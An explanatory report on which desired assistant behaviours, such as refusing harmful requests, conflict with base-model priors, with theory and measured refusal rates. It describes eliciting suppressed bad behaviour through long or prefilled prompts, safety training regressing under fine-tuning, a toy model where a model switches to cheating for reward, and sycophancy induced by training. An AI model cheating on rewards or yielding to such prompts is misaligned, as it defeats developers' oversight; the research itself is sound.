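# Which desired AI behaviours conflict with what language models learn in pretraining

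## Pretraining, post-training and what it means for a behaviour to conflict with the prior

A large language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text. Developers build one in two broad stages. In pretraining, they fit the program to trillions of words of web pages, books, code and scientific papers. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text a user types in. In post-training, they train the base model further until it behaves as an assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that answers questions, follows instructions and declines some requests.

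A base model's prior is the set of probabilities it gives to different behaviours in a stated context. A desired behaviour fits the prior if the base model already makes it likely in the context where developers want it, and conflicts with the prior if the base model makes it unlikely there. Four behaviours matter most here, because assistants often get them wrong: refusing harmful requests, disagreeing with a user who is mistaken, expressing confidence that matches accuracy (calibration), and admitting ignorance. The prior is an obvious possible cause of each failure, but it may be responsible for only some of them.

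### One question, two models

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on post-training, shows how two models continue the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base named George W. Bush, then went on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order on faith-based organisations, plant breeders' rights, and the weekday on which 2009 began. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant that the Allen Institute for AI built on the same base model, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

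Both models produced the right name, so a difference in knowledge doesn't explain their different outputs. The base model continued something that looked like a scraped web page, where one fact about 2006 sits next to other loose facts. An older and clearer example comes from OpenAI's 2022 *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, which compared GPT-3, a base model, with InstructGPT, its post-trained version, on a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old. InstructGPT began to explain. GPT-3 wrote more requests like it, about gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution. That is a sensible prediction, since a lone instruction could easily be an item in a list of exercises.

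### What next-token prediction teaches

Pretraining works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, the model outputs a probability for every possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes an open model pretrained this way on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it.

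Pretraining does not favour text that is true or helpful, but predicting text well takes a lot of knowledge. *The persona selection model*, a 2026 Anthropic essay, gives the example of a worked solution to 347 × 28, which a model can continue correctly only if it has some way of multiplying. A model also has to predict what people will write, and a forum thread is easier to continue with some representation of who is arguing and what they want. The essay compares a base model to an author who can write many characters, which it calls personas.

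A prior therefore depends on context, even though the model's weights stay the same. If the text asks what the capital of Australia is, "Canberra" is nearly certain to follow in an exam's answer key. On a forum, the next line might be "Sydney", a joke, or a complaint about people who can't use a search engine. In a transcript where the next line starts with "Assistant", a polite full sentence is likely. In 2021, Askell and colleagues used this to get a rudimentary assistant out of a base model without further training, by putting fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's request.

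Comparing a model before and after post-training is hard because assistants receive their input in a chat template, a fixed markup that separates the user's turns from the assistant's, and base models have no such template. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) gave the base model exam questions as plain text to complete, and gave the assistant the same phrasing inside its template. Without this matching, a measured difference could come from the prompt rather than the training.

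### What the stages of post-training change

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same objective as pretraining but different data. Developers collect prompts with good responses, and training raises the probability of each token in those responses. SFT provides no way to mark a response as bad. Lambert describes SFT as mostly teaching the model the format of an answer.

In preference training, people or another model judge which of two whole responses is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model to those judgements, then train the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains directly on the judged pairs. Both methods teach the model what to avoid as well as what to produce. Both also reflect the judges' preferences, so if judges like hearing that they are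 right, training will push the model towards agreeing with them.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the judge with a program that checks mathematical answers or runs code against tests. It targets correctness, so any effect on refusals or candour is incidental.

Side effects of this sort are central to *the persona selection model*. It describes post-training as updating a distribution over characters, in which each training example raises the weight of characters who would respond that way. Suppose developers want an assistant to keep its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) private. They could train it to reply that it has no system prompt, or that it can't disclose the prompt. Both replies keep the prompt private, but the first is a lie, and the essay predicts that training on it would make the assistant more likely to lie in other situations.

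How far post-training can overcome the prior may depend on its scale. OpenAI wrote in 2022 that its post-training "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, because it used under 2% of the compute and data of pretraining. Lambert estimates that reinforcement learning used about 5% of the total compute for DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model released in 2025, and he expects the share to keep growing. He once described post-training as drawing out what a base model already contains, but he now thinks this is likely to be true only of lighter post-training. Anthropic is also unsure whether its persona account will fit models with much longer post-training.

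### Odds and log-odds

Odds are a better scale than percentages for how much training has to change a model's behaviour. If a base model refuses a certain request 1% of the time, the odds of refusal are 1 to 99. Raising the rate to 11% multiplies those odds by about twelve. Going from 50% to 60% is also a gain of ten percentage points, but it multiplies the odds by only one and a half.

Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. With base 2, each added unit means one doubling, and people often call the unit a bit. A behaviour at 50% has log-odds of zero, and anything rarer is negative. Here is how many doublings it takes to reach 90%, where the odds are 9 to 1:

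| Starting probability | Odds | Log-odds (base 2) | Doublings to reach 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 to 99 | −6.6 | 9.8 |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | −3.2 | 6.3 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 | 3.2 |

Many papers use natural logarithms, which multiply every log-odds figure by about 0.69 and change nothing else. Log-odds are also the natural scale for theory. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) shows that, under a common form of reinforcement learning, a rare response becomes more likely than a common one only when its reward advantage outweighs its log-odds deficit.

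### Three ways to be against the prior

People who say that a behaviour goes against pretraining can mean at least three different things.

In the loosest sense, a behaviour conflicts with the prior if it is rare in text generally. Refusal is probably an example, because a request for instructions on a web page is usually followed by instructions or a digression, and seldom by a statement that the writer can't help. But a model always responds in a particular context, so rarity across all text predicts little about its behaviour unless the context is also specified.

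In a more useful sense, a behaviour conflicts with the prior if it is rare when the model is writing as an AI assistant. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) defines an "alignment prior" along these lines, as the way a base model spreads its probability over aligned and misaligned behaviours once the prompt has given it a particular persona. The paper measures this by telling a base model that it is an AI assistant, describing a dilemma with two options, and counting how often it picks each. How common a behaviour is under this persona can differ a lot from how common it is in text at large. For example, refusal may be rare across the web but fairly common among fictional and real AI systems. Blunt disagreement is common on forums but may be rare from a servile assistant character.

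Stories about AI seem to influence this character. *The persona selection model* reports a test in which researchers wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's private reasoning, stopping where it would name its secret goal. The model filled in making paperclips, a stock example from writing about AI takeover. Anthropic finds it extremely implausible that post-training rewarded that goal.

Other behaviours use words that are common in text, but the model can't learn from the text when to use them. "I don't know" is the clearest case. People often write it, but they are describing their own ignorance, which has little to do with what the model can answer. A forum user who can't remember when a bridge opened says so, even though the date may appear in a hundred of the model's training documents. Someone writing an encyclopedia entry on a small village knows its population and states it without hedging.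 A model that never learned the number still has to continue the sentence, and a number belongs there, so it tends to make one up.

The log-odds of the phrase "I don't know" don't show whether a model uses it on the right questions. Suppose a base model writes it after 5% of questions, whether or not it would have answered correctly. Training could raise that rate to 90% on all questions, producing an assistant that declines even easy ones, such as naming the capital of France. Developers want a high rate on questions the model would get wrong and a low rate on the rest. In this example the two rates start out equal. Real base models may start with some difference, since writing about obscure subjects contains more expressions of doubt. Measuring that difference requires testing known and unknown questions separately.

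### Base models that have already seen assistants

Many developers end pretraining with midtraining, a late part that uses a smaller, chosen set of documents, and they deliberately include assistant-style text in it. Recent base models are therefore not simply records of human writing. Ettinger and colleagues published the full recipe for Olmo 3. About 6% of its 100-billion-token midtraining mix is instruction data, with 1.1 billion tokens from the examples behind Tülu 3's SFT and 5 billion from Flan, a collection of academic tasks rephrased as instructions. Another 8% or so is synthetic reasoning traces, in which existing AI models work through problems. Ordinary web pages and scientific PDFs make up roughly a third of the mix.

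The Olmo team stripped out the chat markup and left only blank lines between turns. When they kept the markup's special tokens in, the model emitted them in its own output, and its score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, fell from 49 to 0, mainly because the scoring program could no longer find the answers. An Olmo 3 base model therefore has no chat template, but it has trained on more than a million documents of assistant data. The practice predates Olmo 3, since its predecessor's midtraining mix included 17 billion tokens of Flan, according to *OLMo-Detect* (2026).

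Other assistant text gets into pretraining data by accident, because people post it online. *What is the base model simulation of human ai assistant*, a LessWrong post from 2025, cites Anthropic's report in its Claude 4 documentation that an early checkpoint (a saved copy from partway through training) sometimes produced text resembling the published transcripts of a well-known experiment on AI deception. Only older base models are free of synthetic text. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) describes OpenAI's davinci-002 as the last model in its comparison that did not train on the output of earlier models.

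A behaviour can conflict with GPT-3's prior but fit that of a 2025 base model, so any claim that a behaviour conflicts with the prior needs to name the model. If a recent base model refuses readily, part of that tendency may come from the post-training of another assistant whose outputs were in the pretraining data.

### Three outcomes and a simple hypothesis

Training difficulty is how much data, reward or change to the model it takes to make a behaviour reliable. Researchers can count the examples or training steps needed to reach a fixed rate, or measure how far the model's output probabilities have moved from their starting values. Li and Liu offer another measure, the number of samples it takes for the behaviour to appear at all. A behaviour with a probability of 1% has about a 63% chance of appearing at least once in a hundred samples, which gives reinforcement learning something to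 reward. At one in a million, reinforcement learning has almost nothing to reward, but SFT can still supply written examples, so difficulty depends partly on the training method.

Robustness is how well a trained behaviour holds when the prompts change and the weights stay fixed. Researchers usually test it by measuring the behaviour under plain prompts and again under pressure, then reporting the size of the drop. The pressure might come from a user who insists on a wrong answer, a long series of invented examples in which the assistant complies with every request, or an attacker who writes the first words of the assistant's response so that it begins by complying.

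Regression is the partial or full loss of a trained behaviour when developers train the model further on something else. Measuring it requires checkpoints from before and after the further training. Behaviours that agree with the prior can also regress. Tice and colleagues gave one base model a strong tendency to make aligned choices, and standard post-training slightly weakened that tendency.

The simple hypothesis is that behaviours against the prior should be harder to train, easier to break and first to be lost, all because of their low starting log-odds. A commenter on *the persona selection model* at LessWrong explained the first prediction by saying that small changes to a model are easier than large ones, so it helps to ask how many bits of evidence would lift an initially disfavoured idea to a given level. The other two predictions also assume that the original leaning survives underneath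 the training and comes back when something disturbs that training.

Another commenter there raised an objection that also applies to the hypothesis. As evidence, the essay cites the finding that models trained to write insecure code become malicious in general, since malicious characters write such code. The commenter argued that the same theory could have explained the models staying benign, because most insecure code comes from well-meaning programmers who don't know better. The essay's defenders disputed the example, pointing out that the training code looked egregious. Still, someone could easily see a behaviour break and decide afterwards that it conflicted with the prior. In a fair test, researchers would measure the base model first, in a matched context, and make their prediction before anyone looks at the training results.

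## What theory predicts about behaviours that start out unlikely

The simple hypothesis is that behaviours that go against the prior are harder to train, break more easily and regress first. Theory gives good support to the first part, though how much harder they are to train depends on the training method. Support for the other two parts is weaker, because the main theories disagree about what makes a model revert.

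### Reward with a penalty for moving

Theorists usually model RLHF as a trade-off between raising the model's average reward and keeping the model close to the base model. The penalty for drifting away uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. It can be estimated by sampling responses from the new model, dividing each response's probability under the new model by its probability under the base model, and averaging the logarithms of those ratios. The KL divergence is zero when the two models are identical, and it is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural.

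Write p(y) for the base model's probability of a response y, q(y) for the trained model's probability, and r(y) for the reward. Training then maximises

average reward under q − (1/β) × KL(q‖p)

where a larger β means a weaker penalty. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, give the solution in this notation:

q(y) ∝ p(y) × exp(β × r(y))

The new probability is proportional to the old one times an exponential of the reward. When a little probability is added to y, the objective changes at a rate of r(y) − (1/β) × (ln[q(y)/p(y)] + 1). At the optimum this rate must be the same for every response, because otherwise shifting probability from one response to another would improve the objective. Setting the rate equal to a constant and solving for q(y) gives the formula. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026)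 contains a version of this proof and describes the result as an exponential tilt of the base model.

Now sort the responses to one prompt into two classes, such as refusals and everything else, and suppose that every response in a class earns the same reward. Dividing one class's probability by the other's gives

new log-odds = old log-odds + β × (reward gap)

So the prior and the reward simply add. Within each class, the responses keep their old proportions.

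### From 30% and from 0.1%

Suppose developers want a behaviour to occur 95% of the time, which means odds of 19 to 1, or natural log-odds of 2.9. A behaviour with a base rate of 30% starts at log-odds of −0.8, and one with a base rate of 0.1% starts at −6.9.

| Base rate | β × reward gap needed for 95% | KL divergence from the base model | Average samples until the behaviour first appears |
|---|---|---|---|
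| 30% | 3.8 nats | 0.96 nats | about 3 |
| 0.1% | 9.9 nats | 6.4 nats | 1,000 |

The rare behaviour starts out 300 times less likely but needs only 2.6 times as much reward, because reward acts on a logarithmic scale. The difference still matters when the reward is fixed, since the 3.8 nats that lift the common behaviour to 95% would leave the rare one at about 4%. Developers can increase the effect of the same reward by raising β, but this also amplifies every other difference in reward. Dierking and colleagues warn that a slight majority among the people judging responses can turn into a strong preference in the model.

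These figures assume that the base model gives the behaviour some probability, that the reward identifies it correctly, and that training runs all the way to the optimum. The formula also treats each prompt separately, but real models use the same weights for every prompt, so changing the response to one can affect the others. Some developers leave out the KL penalty altogether. β is then in effect infinite, and the formula puts all the probability on the best-rewarded response, however rare it was in the base model. The prior then affects only the choice between equally rewarded responses and how long training takes.

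### Finding something to reward

The bigger problem is how long training takes, because reinforcement learning can reward only what the model already produces. Geodesic is a group studying how a model's starting point affects later training, and its 2026 post *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* works through a case with only a few possible actions. At each step, the push on an action is proportional to its advantage (how much better than average its reward is) times its current probability, so a rare action gets a small push even when its reward is well above average.

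Suppose there are only two responses, the desired one earns a reward of 1 and the other 0, and the steps are very small. Under this rule, the probability of the desired response takes about 36 times as long to reach 95% from 0.1% as it does from 30%. For SFT, where the developer supplies the desired response, the ratio is about 1.3. So a low base rate may be a serious obstacle for reinforcement learning but a minor one for SFT.

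In the toy model, if two actions earn the same reward, training reinforces the initially likelier one more strongly, and the gap between them keeps growing. This could apply to tone or candour in a run that rewards only correct answers. If the rewards differ, the better-rewarded action eventually becomes more likely. In one of the post's examples, a model can solve 80% of its tasks honestly but can cheat on all of them. When cheating starts out rare, the model learns the honest approach first, then switches to cheating as training continues. Making honesty likelier at the start delays the switch but doesn't prevent it. Geodesic stresses that toy models don't show that language models behave this way. *Physics of RL*, another toy analysis, suggests that a wider variety of training tasks can make up for a lower starting probability, at least for reasoning about how to get reward.

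Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show more generally that traits in a model under training follow the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how selection changes the average of a trait. If each response either has a trait or lacks it, the trait's frequency p changes in one training step by p(1 − p)(a − b), where a is the average factor by which the step multiplies the probability of responses with the trait, and b is the same average for responses without it. If p is zero, it can't change, however much reward the trait would have earned.

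The rule also applies to traits that nobody meant to train. Soubki and colleagues trained a small assistant model on multiple-choice arithmetic, with a suggested answer in each prompt, and rewarded only correct answers. When the suggestions were right at least half the time, the resulting models followed almost every wrong suggestion in a later test. The paper's sample question has four options, so a suggestion that is right half the time is much more accurate than a random guess. Sycophancy in a trained model is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the base model tended toward it.

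### Eliciting a behaviour and creating one

Li and Liu propose counting a behaviour as within a model's reach if the model can produce it with a limited amount of sampling, search and training. They call the set of such behaviours the model's accessible support. Non-zero probability would be too weak a test, because in principle a language model gives almost any text some tiny probability. Post-training elicits a behaviour when it makes one already in this set more reliable, and creates a behaviour when it adds a new one to the set.

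Li and Liu describe a model's possible behaviours as a landscape. Some lie in basins, where ordinary sampling produces them often. Others lie in tails and appear only once in many samples. Reinforcement learning can suddenly make a tail behaviour much more frequent, which is easy to mistake for creating it. Other behaviours sit behind barriers because the model must first complete a series of unlikely steps, as in a long proof. More reward doesn't help much with these unless the model's search also changes, for example through credit for intermediate steps or access to tools. Beyond the barriers are behaviours the model has effectively no chance of producing without new information. SFT can supply that information, so Li and Liu reject the idea that SFT only elicits behaviours and reinforcement learning creates them. *Echo Chamber* (Zhao, Meterez and colleagues, 2025) also describes reinforcement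 learning after pretraining as amplifying behaviours the model has already learned.

Refusing, disagreeing and admitting ignorance take only a sentence or two of ordinary language. These responses are probably in the basins or tails of most base models, so training would only need to elicit them. But this applies only to producing the words. We can't use a formula that treats each prompt separately to determine whether one set of weights can match "I don't know" to the right questions.

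### Prompts that bring a behaviour back

The tilting formula never reduces a response's probability to zero, so behaviour that training suppressed remains possible. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Wies and colleagues, 2024) proves that, under certain assumptions, some prompt will always bring it back. The paper's framework, Behavior Expectation Bounds, scores each sentence from −1 for very bad behaviour to +1 for very good. It treats the model as a mixture of a badly behaved component with a small weight α and a well-behaved component with weight 1 − α.

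A prompt acts as evidence about which component is writing. If the prompt is full of sentences typical of the bad component, the model's continuation will increasingly come from that component too. Suppose each such sentence supplies, on average, more than d nats of evidence. Then there is a prompt of

(1/d) × (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

sentences that brings the model's average score to within ε of the bad component's level, or below it. Here that level means a negative score that the bad component's average never exceeds, whatever the prompt.

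Because α appears inside a logarithm, suppressing a behaviour further adds little protection. For Llama 2 models, Wolf and colleagues estimate that ln(1/α) could be between 18 and 30, which puts α between about one in 66 million and one in ten trillion. Yet their fit for the 13-billion-parameter chat model implied that about three sentences would be enough to elicit bad behaviour, which was close to what they observed. They couldn't extract the model's real bad component, so they substituted a copy fine-tuned to behave badly.

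The proof assumes that the two components stay distinguishable however long the prompt gets, that the bad one stays bad after any prompt, and that the attacker can write text like the bad component's. It doesn't apply if training has removed the behaviour completely. The attack is harder in a conversation, because each good reply from the model is evidence for the good component, and the attacker's messages have to outweigh it.

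If two unwanted behaviours have the same α and d after post-training, the guarantee is the same for both, even if one dominated the base model and the other was always rare. A behaviour's frequency before post-training could still matter indirectly, by making α harder to reduce. Post-training may also change d. Wolf and colleagues found that d was about five times larger in the chat model than in the pretrained one, and they conjecture that RLHF makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier for a prompt to single out. The bound can't rank behaviours by robustness, because it gives a prompt length that is sufficient to elicit the behaviour, and a shorter prompt might also work.

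### Elasticity and the size of the dataset

Further training, unlike prompting, changes a model's weights. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that this training should damage what the model learned in post-training far more than what it learned in pretraining. They start from the fact that prediction is equivalent to compression, since a model that gives a text high probability can encode it in few bits. They then treat the model as a compressor of three datasets: a huge one from pretraining, a much smaller one from alignment training, and a still smaller one from any later training.

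Under Ji and colleagues' theorem, as the last dataset grows, the model's fit to both earlier datasets gets worse, but its fit to the alignment data worsens about k times as fast, where k is the size of the pretraining data divided by the size of the alignment data. For Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining and a hypothetical billion tokens of alignment data, k would be 5,900. They call this elasticity and compare it to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further. They also report experiments in which aligned models drift back towards their pretrained behaviour.

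This is the most direct theoretical support for the idea that the prior survives post-training and comes back, but it depends heavily on how the model represents training. The theorem assumes that the probabilities of texts in each dataset follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few texts have most of the probability, and that a finite model captures only the first few tokens of each response. If the datasets had no responses in common and the compressor had unlimited capacity, adding new data would shrink the probability of every old response by the same factor, and the fit to both datasets would worsen equally. The factor of k must therefore come from the other assumptions.

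The theorem also pools the three datasets, so it does not account for the order of training, which is central to the question of what later training erases. It measures the strength of training by the amount of data, which suits reinforcement learning poorly because the model generates its own examples and a single reward rule can shape millions of them.

### Rebound and driving forces

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, follow a model's probabilities one training step at a time and arrive at a different source of instability. Let p now be the probability that the model gives an aligned response, for example that it refuses a harmful request. Developers then run SFT on new data. In the simplest case, one small step changes p in proportion to

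p(1 − p) × (driving force + rebound force)

The driving force depends on the new data, and is positive if the data look more like the model's aligned responses than its unaligned ones. The rebound force depends on the model's current outputs. SFT raises the probability of the tokens in the data, which lowers the probability of what the model currently produces, with the largest effect on the most likely tokens.

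The full theorem contains a kernel, which records how much an update on one piece of text changes the model's predictions on another. The identity kernel is the case where an update affects only the tokens it directly concerns. If aligned and unaligned responses also use different tokens, the rebound force becomes

−p × A + (1 − p) × U

Here A measures how narrow the aligned responses are. It is the sum of the squared probabilities of the possible next tokens, given that the response will be aligned. If all refusals start with the same token, A is 1 at the first token. If their first tokens are evenly spread over ten options, A is 0.1. U is the same measure for unaligned responses.

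For a model that refuses 95% of the time, with U at 0.1, the rebound force is about −0.95 if every refusal has the same opening and −0.09 if refusals are split equally among ten openings. The force disappears at a refusal rate of 9% with one opening and 50% with ten. The calculation does not use the base model's original refusal rate. The narrowness of the behaviour determines where the force pushes the model, so a narrow, strongly misaligned state would also be unstable.

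The factor p(1 − p) from the Price equation converts a change in log-odds into a change in probability. It is greatest at 50% and close to zero when a behaviour is nearly certain or nearly absent. An assistant that goes from refusing 99.9% of the time to 99% has lost a third of its log-odds, but the change might barely show up in a test with a few hundred prompts. A behaviour can therefore erode for some time before anyone notices.

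Huang and colleagues also predict that earlier training still affects a model after its refusal rate has fallen back to where it started. That training may have reshaped what the model's refusals look like, which would strengthen the driving force when developers show it refusals again. The more training the model had the first time, the faster it should relearn to refuse.

The theorem covers only SFT on limited data and assumes that the kernel stays fairly stable during training. Nobody can measure the forces directly in a large model, so Huang and colleagues describe their experiments as checks that the overall pattern fits. The identity kernel is also a severe simplification, because a real model generalises from one text to another. Pretraining could still affect the result through the kernel, since it shapes which texts the model treats as similar.

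### RL's Razor

How much later training erases may also depend on the method. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) argues that reinforcement learning tends to find the solution closest to the model it started from. The paper proves that if we sample responses from a model and keep only those a program marks right, the resulting distribution has the smallest KL divergence from the model among all distributions that are always right. It also proves that reinforcement learning with a binary reward converges to the closest perfect solution the model can represent, if the set of possible models satisfies some mathematical conditions. SFT has no such tendency, because its examples can come from anywhere.

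They tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, and by training a model that controls a robot arm. The reinforcement learning runs had no KL penalty. When the two methods produced similar gains on the new task, reinforcement learning left scores on unrelated tests almost unchanged, while SFT lowered them. The KL divergence between the old and new models, measured on the new task, predicted how much a model forgot. It accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-classification experiment and 71% in the language models.

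In the image experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues also built an SFT dataset that was as close as possible to the starting model while still fully correct. Training on it caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did, so how far training moves a model seems to matter more than which algorithm is used. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also traces the advantage of reinforcement learning to on-policy data, which the model generates itself as it trains. In its experiments, SFT caused much less forgetting when the model generated new examples every epoch, but generating them once from the initial model was not enough.

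This suggests that training against the prior also damages other behaviours. The table's KL figures, 0.96 and 6.4 nats, differ by a factor of nearly seven, which may exaggerate how much more damage the rare behaviour does. Shenfeld and colleagues' best predictor of damage is the KL divergence in the other direction, averaged over the old model's responses. By that measure, the two behaviours in the worked example come to 1.5 and 3.0 nats, so training the rare one moves the model about twice as far.

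For regression, it matters that the starting model need not be the base model. If developers teach an assistant to refuse and then use reinforcement learning to improve its mathematics, the starting model is the one that refuses, and staying close to it helps preserve the refusals. Shenfeld and colleagues don't know why larger shifts cause more forgetting, or whether the pattern holds for the largest models.

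### Where the accounts disagree

The hypothesis that behaviours against the prior are the first to regress assumes that something pulls a model back towards its pretraining. Ji and colleagues' theorem predicts such a pull. In Huang and colleagues' account, any narrow, strongly trained state is unstable, whatever the base model did. Shenfeld and colleagues argue that regression depends on how far the later training moves the model.

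Both Ji's account and Huang's predict reversals of safety training, so such reversals can't decide between them. Huang and colleagues also report that models trained to misbehave quickly recover when trained on harmless data. This doesn't decide between the accounts either, because the base models weren't broadly misaligned, so recovery was also a return to the prior.

A better test would start with a desired behaviour that pretraining already makes likely. Suppose a base model does something 60% of the time, and developers raise the rate to 99% with examples that all use one fixed template, then fine-tune the model on unrelated text. If pretraining causes the drop, the rate should fall back towards 60% and stop there. If the narrow training examples cause it, the rate could fall well below 60%, and a second model trained to 99% with varied examples should lose less.

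The accounts also differ on how quickly a model relearns a behaviour after its rate has fallen back to the original level. On a simple reading of elasticity, the model is back where it began, so relearning should take about as long as learning did the first time. Huang and colleagues predict that it will be faster.

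## Refusing harmful requests, before and after post-training

In tests of base models, most refused between a sixth and a half of harmful requests, and one recent model refused almost all of them. These results contradict what researchers commonly assumed in 2024, that models learn to refuse only in post-training. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), a study of model internals, stated that "base models do not refuse harmful requests".

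### Rates before and after

In *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?*, Peng, Rong and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful requests from the GuidedBench test set to three base models and to their instruct versions, which developers have post-trained to follow instructions. They didn't use jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals). The last column below shows how many times the odds of refusal doubled from the base model to the instruct version, calculated from their refusal rates.

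| Model | Base version refused | Instruct version refused | Doublings of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 97.5% | 100% | – |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 47.5% | 96.0% | 4.7 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 29.5% | 85.5% | 3.8 |

Qwen has no figure because its instruct version refused all 200 requests, which makes the odds infinite. The other two models' odds of refusing doubled four or five times, while a behaviour that starts at 0.1% needs about 14 doublings to reach 95%. These figures are rough, since a rate over 200 requests can combine requests the model nearly always refuses with others it nearly always answers. They also can't show that a low starting rate makes refusal harder to train. Ministral started lowest and ended lowest, but its developer may have wanted fewer refusals.

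Other base models gave similar results. *SafeEvo* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured refusal rates of 48.0% for Llama-3-8B, 35.2% for Qwen-2.5-7B and 15.6% for Mistral-7B-v0.1 on harmful questions from the BeaverTails dataset. *Base LLMs refuse too* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) tested Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B on 100 harmful instructions. On average, the base models refused 48% of them and the matching chat models refused 90%.

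But some recent base models still refuse very little. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, gave 60 harmful prompts to five checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The base model rarely refused, whereas the SFT checkpoint and all later ones refused nearly every prompt. Post-training does not guarantee refusal either. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports that Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 complied with about 70% of harmful requests. It refused far less often than the base version of Qwen3.5, although the two tests used different requests.

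### Responses that neither refuse nor help

A base model that doesn't refuse a harmful request may not answer it either. It may repeat the request, change the subject or write nonsense, so Yu and colleagues counted refusals and harmful answers separately. Mistral-7B-v0.1 refused only 15.6% of the BeaverTails questions, but it gave harmful answers to just 42% of the requests in HarmBench, another test set. The two figures don't have to add up to 100% because the requests differ, but a gap this large suggests that many of the model's responses were neither refusals nor harmful answers.

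The measured refusal rate also depends on how responses are generated and scored. Kissane and colleagues counted a response as a refusal if it began with a stock phrase such as "I cannot", "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". They expected this to miss some refusals, and it could also count a harmful answer that opens with an apology. They also had the model pick its most likely next token at every step, so it may never refuse a request that it would refuse in 40% of random samples, and may always refuse one that it would refuse in 60%. Their 48% is therefore the share of requests that the model refused, and doesn't give the probability that it would refuse any particular one.

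In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to judge models' responses to 330 harmful instructions. Base Llama-2-7B gave harmful responses 68.6% of the time and base Gemma-7B 85.4%, while their post-trained versions did so 0% and 2.1% of the time. When Qi and colleagues started the base models' responses with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rates fell to 2.1% and 1.0%. So these base models could already continue a refusal, and mainly lacked a tendency to start one. In Li and Liu's terms, post-training that teaches such a model to refuse elicits a behaviour rather than creating it.

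### How the prompt changes the rate

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* gave its base models only the instruction, which doesn't show who should reply, or whether anyone should. Kissane and colleagues always marked the second speaker as an assistant. Qwen 1.5 0.5B worked with the chat template of its post-trained version, but Gemma 2 9B mostly repeated the instruction or produced nonsense when given its own. They therefore adjusted Gemma's template, including by labelling the second speaker "assistant" instead of "model". For LLaMA 1, they used only the labels "USER" and "ASSISTANT", and left out the system prompt of its chat version, Vicuna, so that the base model wouldn't pick up the behaviour from the prompt.

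That system prompt can greatly increase refusals. In a follow-up test in the comments under *Base LLMs refuse too*, Pythia 12B, an older open model, refused 13% of harmful requests with bare "User" and "Assistant" labels and 100% with the Vicuna system prompt. The prompt describes a chat between a curious user and an AI assistant that gives helpful, detailed and polite answers, with no mention of refusing.

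However, many of Pythia's refusals were what Kissane and colleagues call "incompetent", meaning that the response claims not to understand the request or not to be able to fulfil it. The comment doesn't report how often Pythia refused harmless requests under the same prompt. If it refused those too, the 100% refusal rate would reflect a generally unhelpful character more than any reaction to harm.

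### Why base models refuse

One possible reason is that people decline requests in ordinary text. LLaMA 1's web data dates from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, yet the model refused about half of the harmful requests. Pythia's training data, the Pile, is older still, so chatbot transcripts can't be necessary for refusal. A commenter on the post guessed that sentences like "Sorry, I can't help with that. I don't know how to" are extremely common online. This fits LLaMA 1's refusals, which were often short, blunt and incompetent, while Vicuna's were long and moralistic. But another commenter searched the Pile for refusals like Pythia's and found none.

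Chatbot text probably explains some of the refusals in newer models. Kissane and colleagues noticed that the base versions of Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 often refused in the style of a chat model. Indirect evidence also suggests that chatbot prose is spreading into the texts developers collect. *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2025) found forms of the word "underscore", which chatbots favour, in about 20% of one database's open-access papers in 2024, up from 3.6% in 2022. But this finding only concerns vocabulary, and polished academic prose contains few refusals. A recent corpus also isn't enough to make a model refuse, since OLMo 2 1B came out in 2025.

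Developers also shape pretraining data directly. Commenters on *Base LLMs refuse too* quoted Google's report on Gemma 2, which says Google filtered the pretraining data to reduce unsafe utterances. They also quoted Alibaba's report on Qwen2, the successor to the Qwen model in the test. Alibaba used earlier Qwen models to filter and write pretraining data, and added instruction data. Peng and colleagues suggest that filtering or added safety examples may explain the refusals they measured. In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), safety-focused data cut a base model's rate of harmful answers from 44% to 11%.

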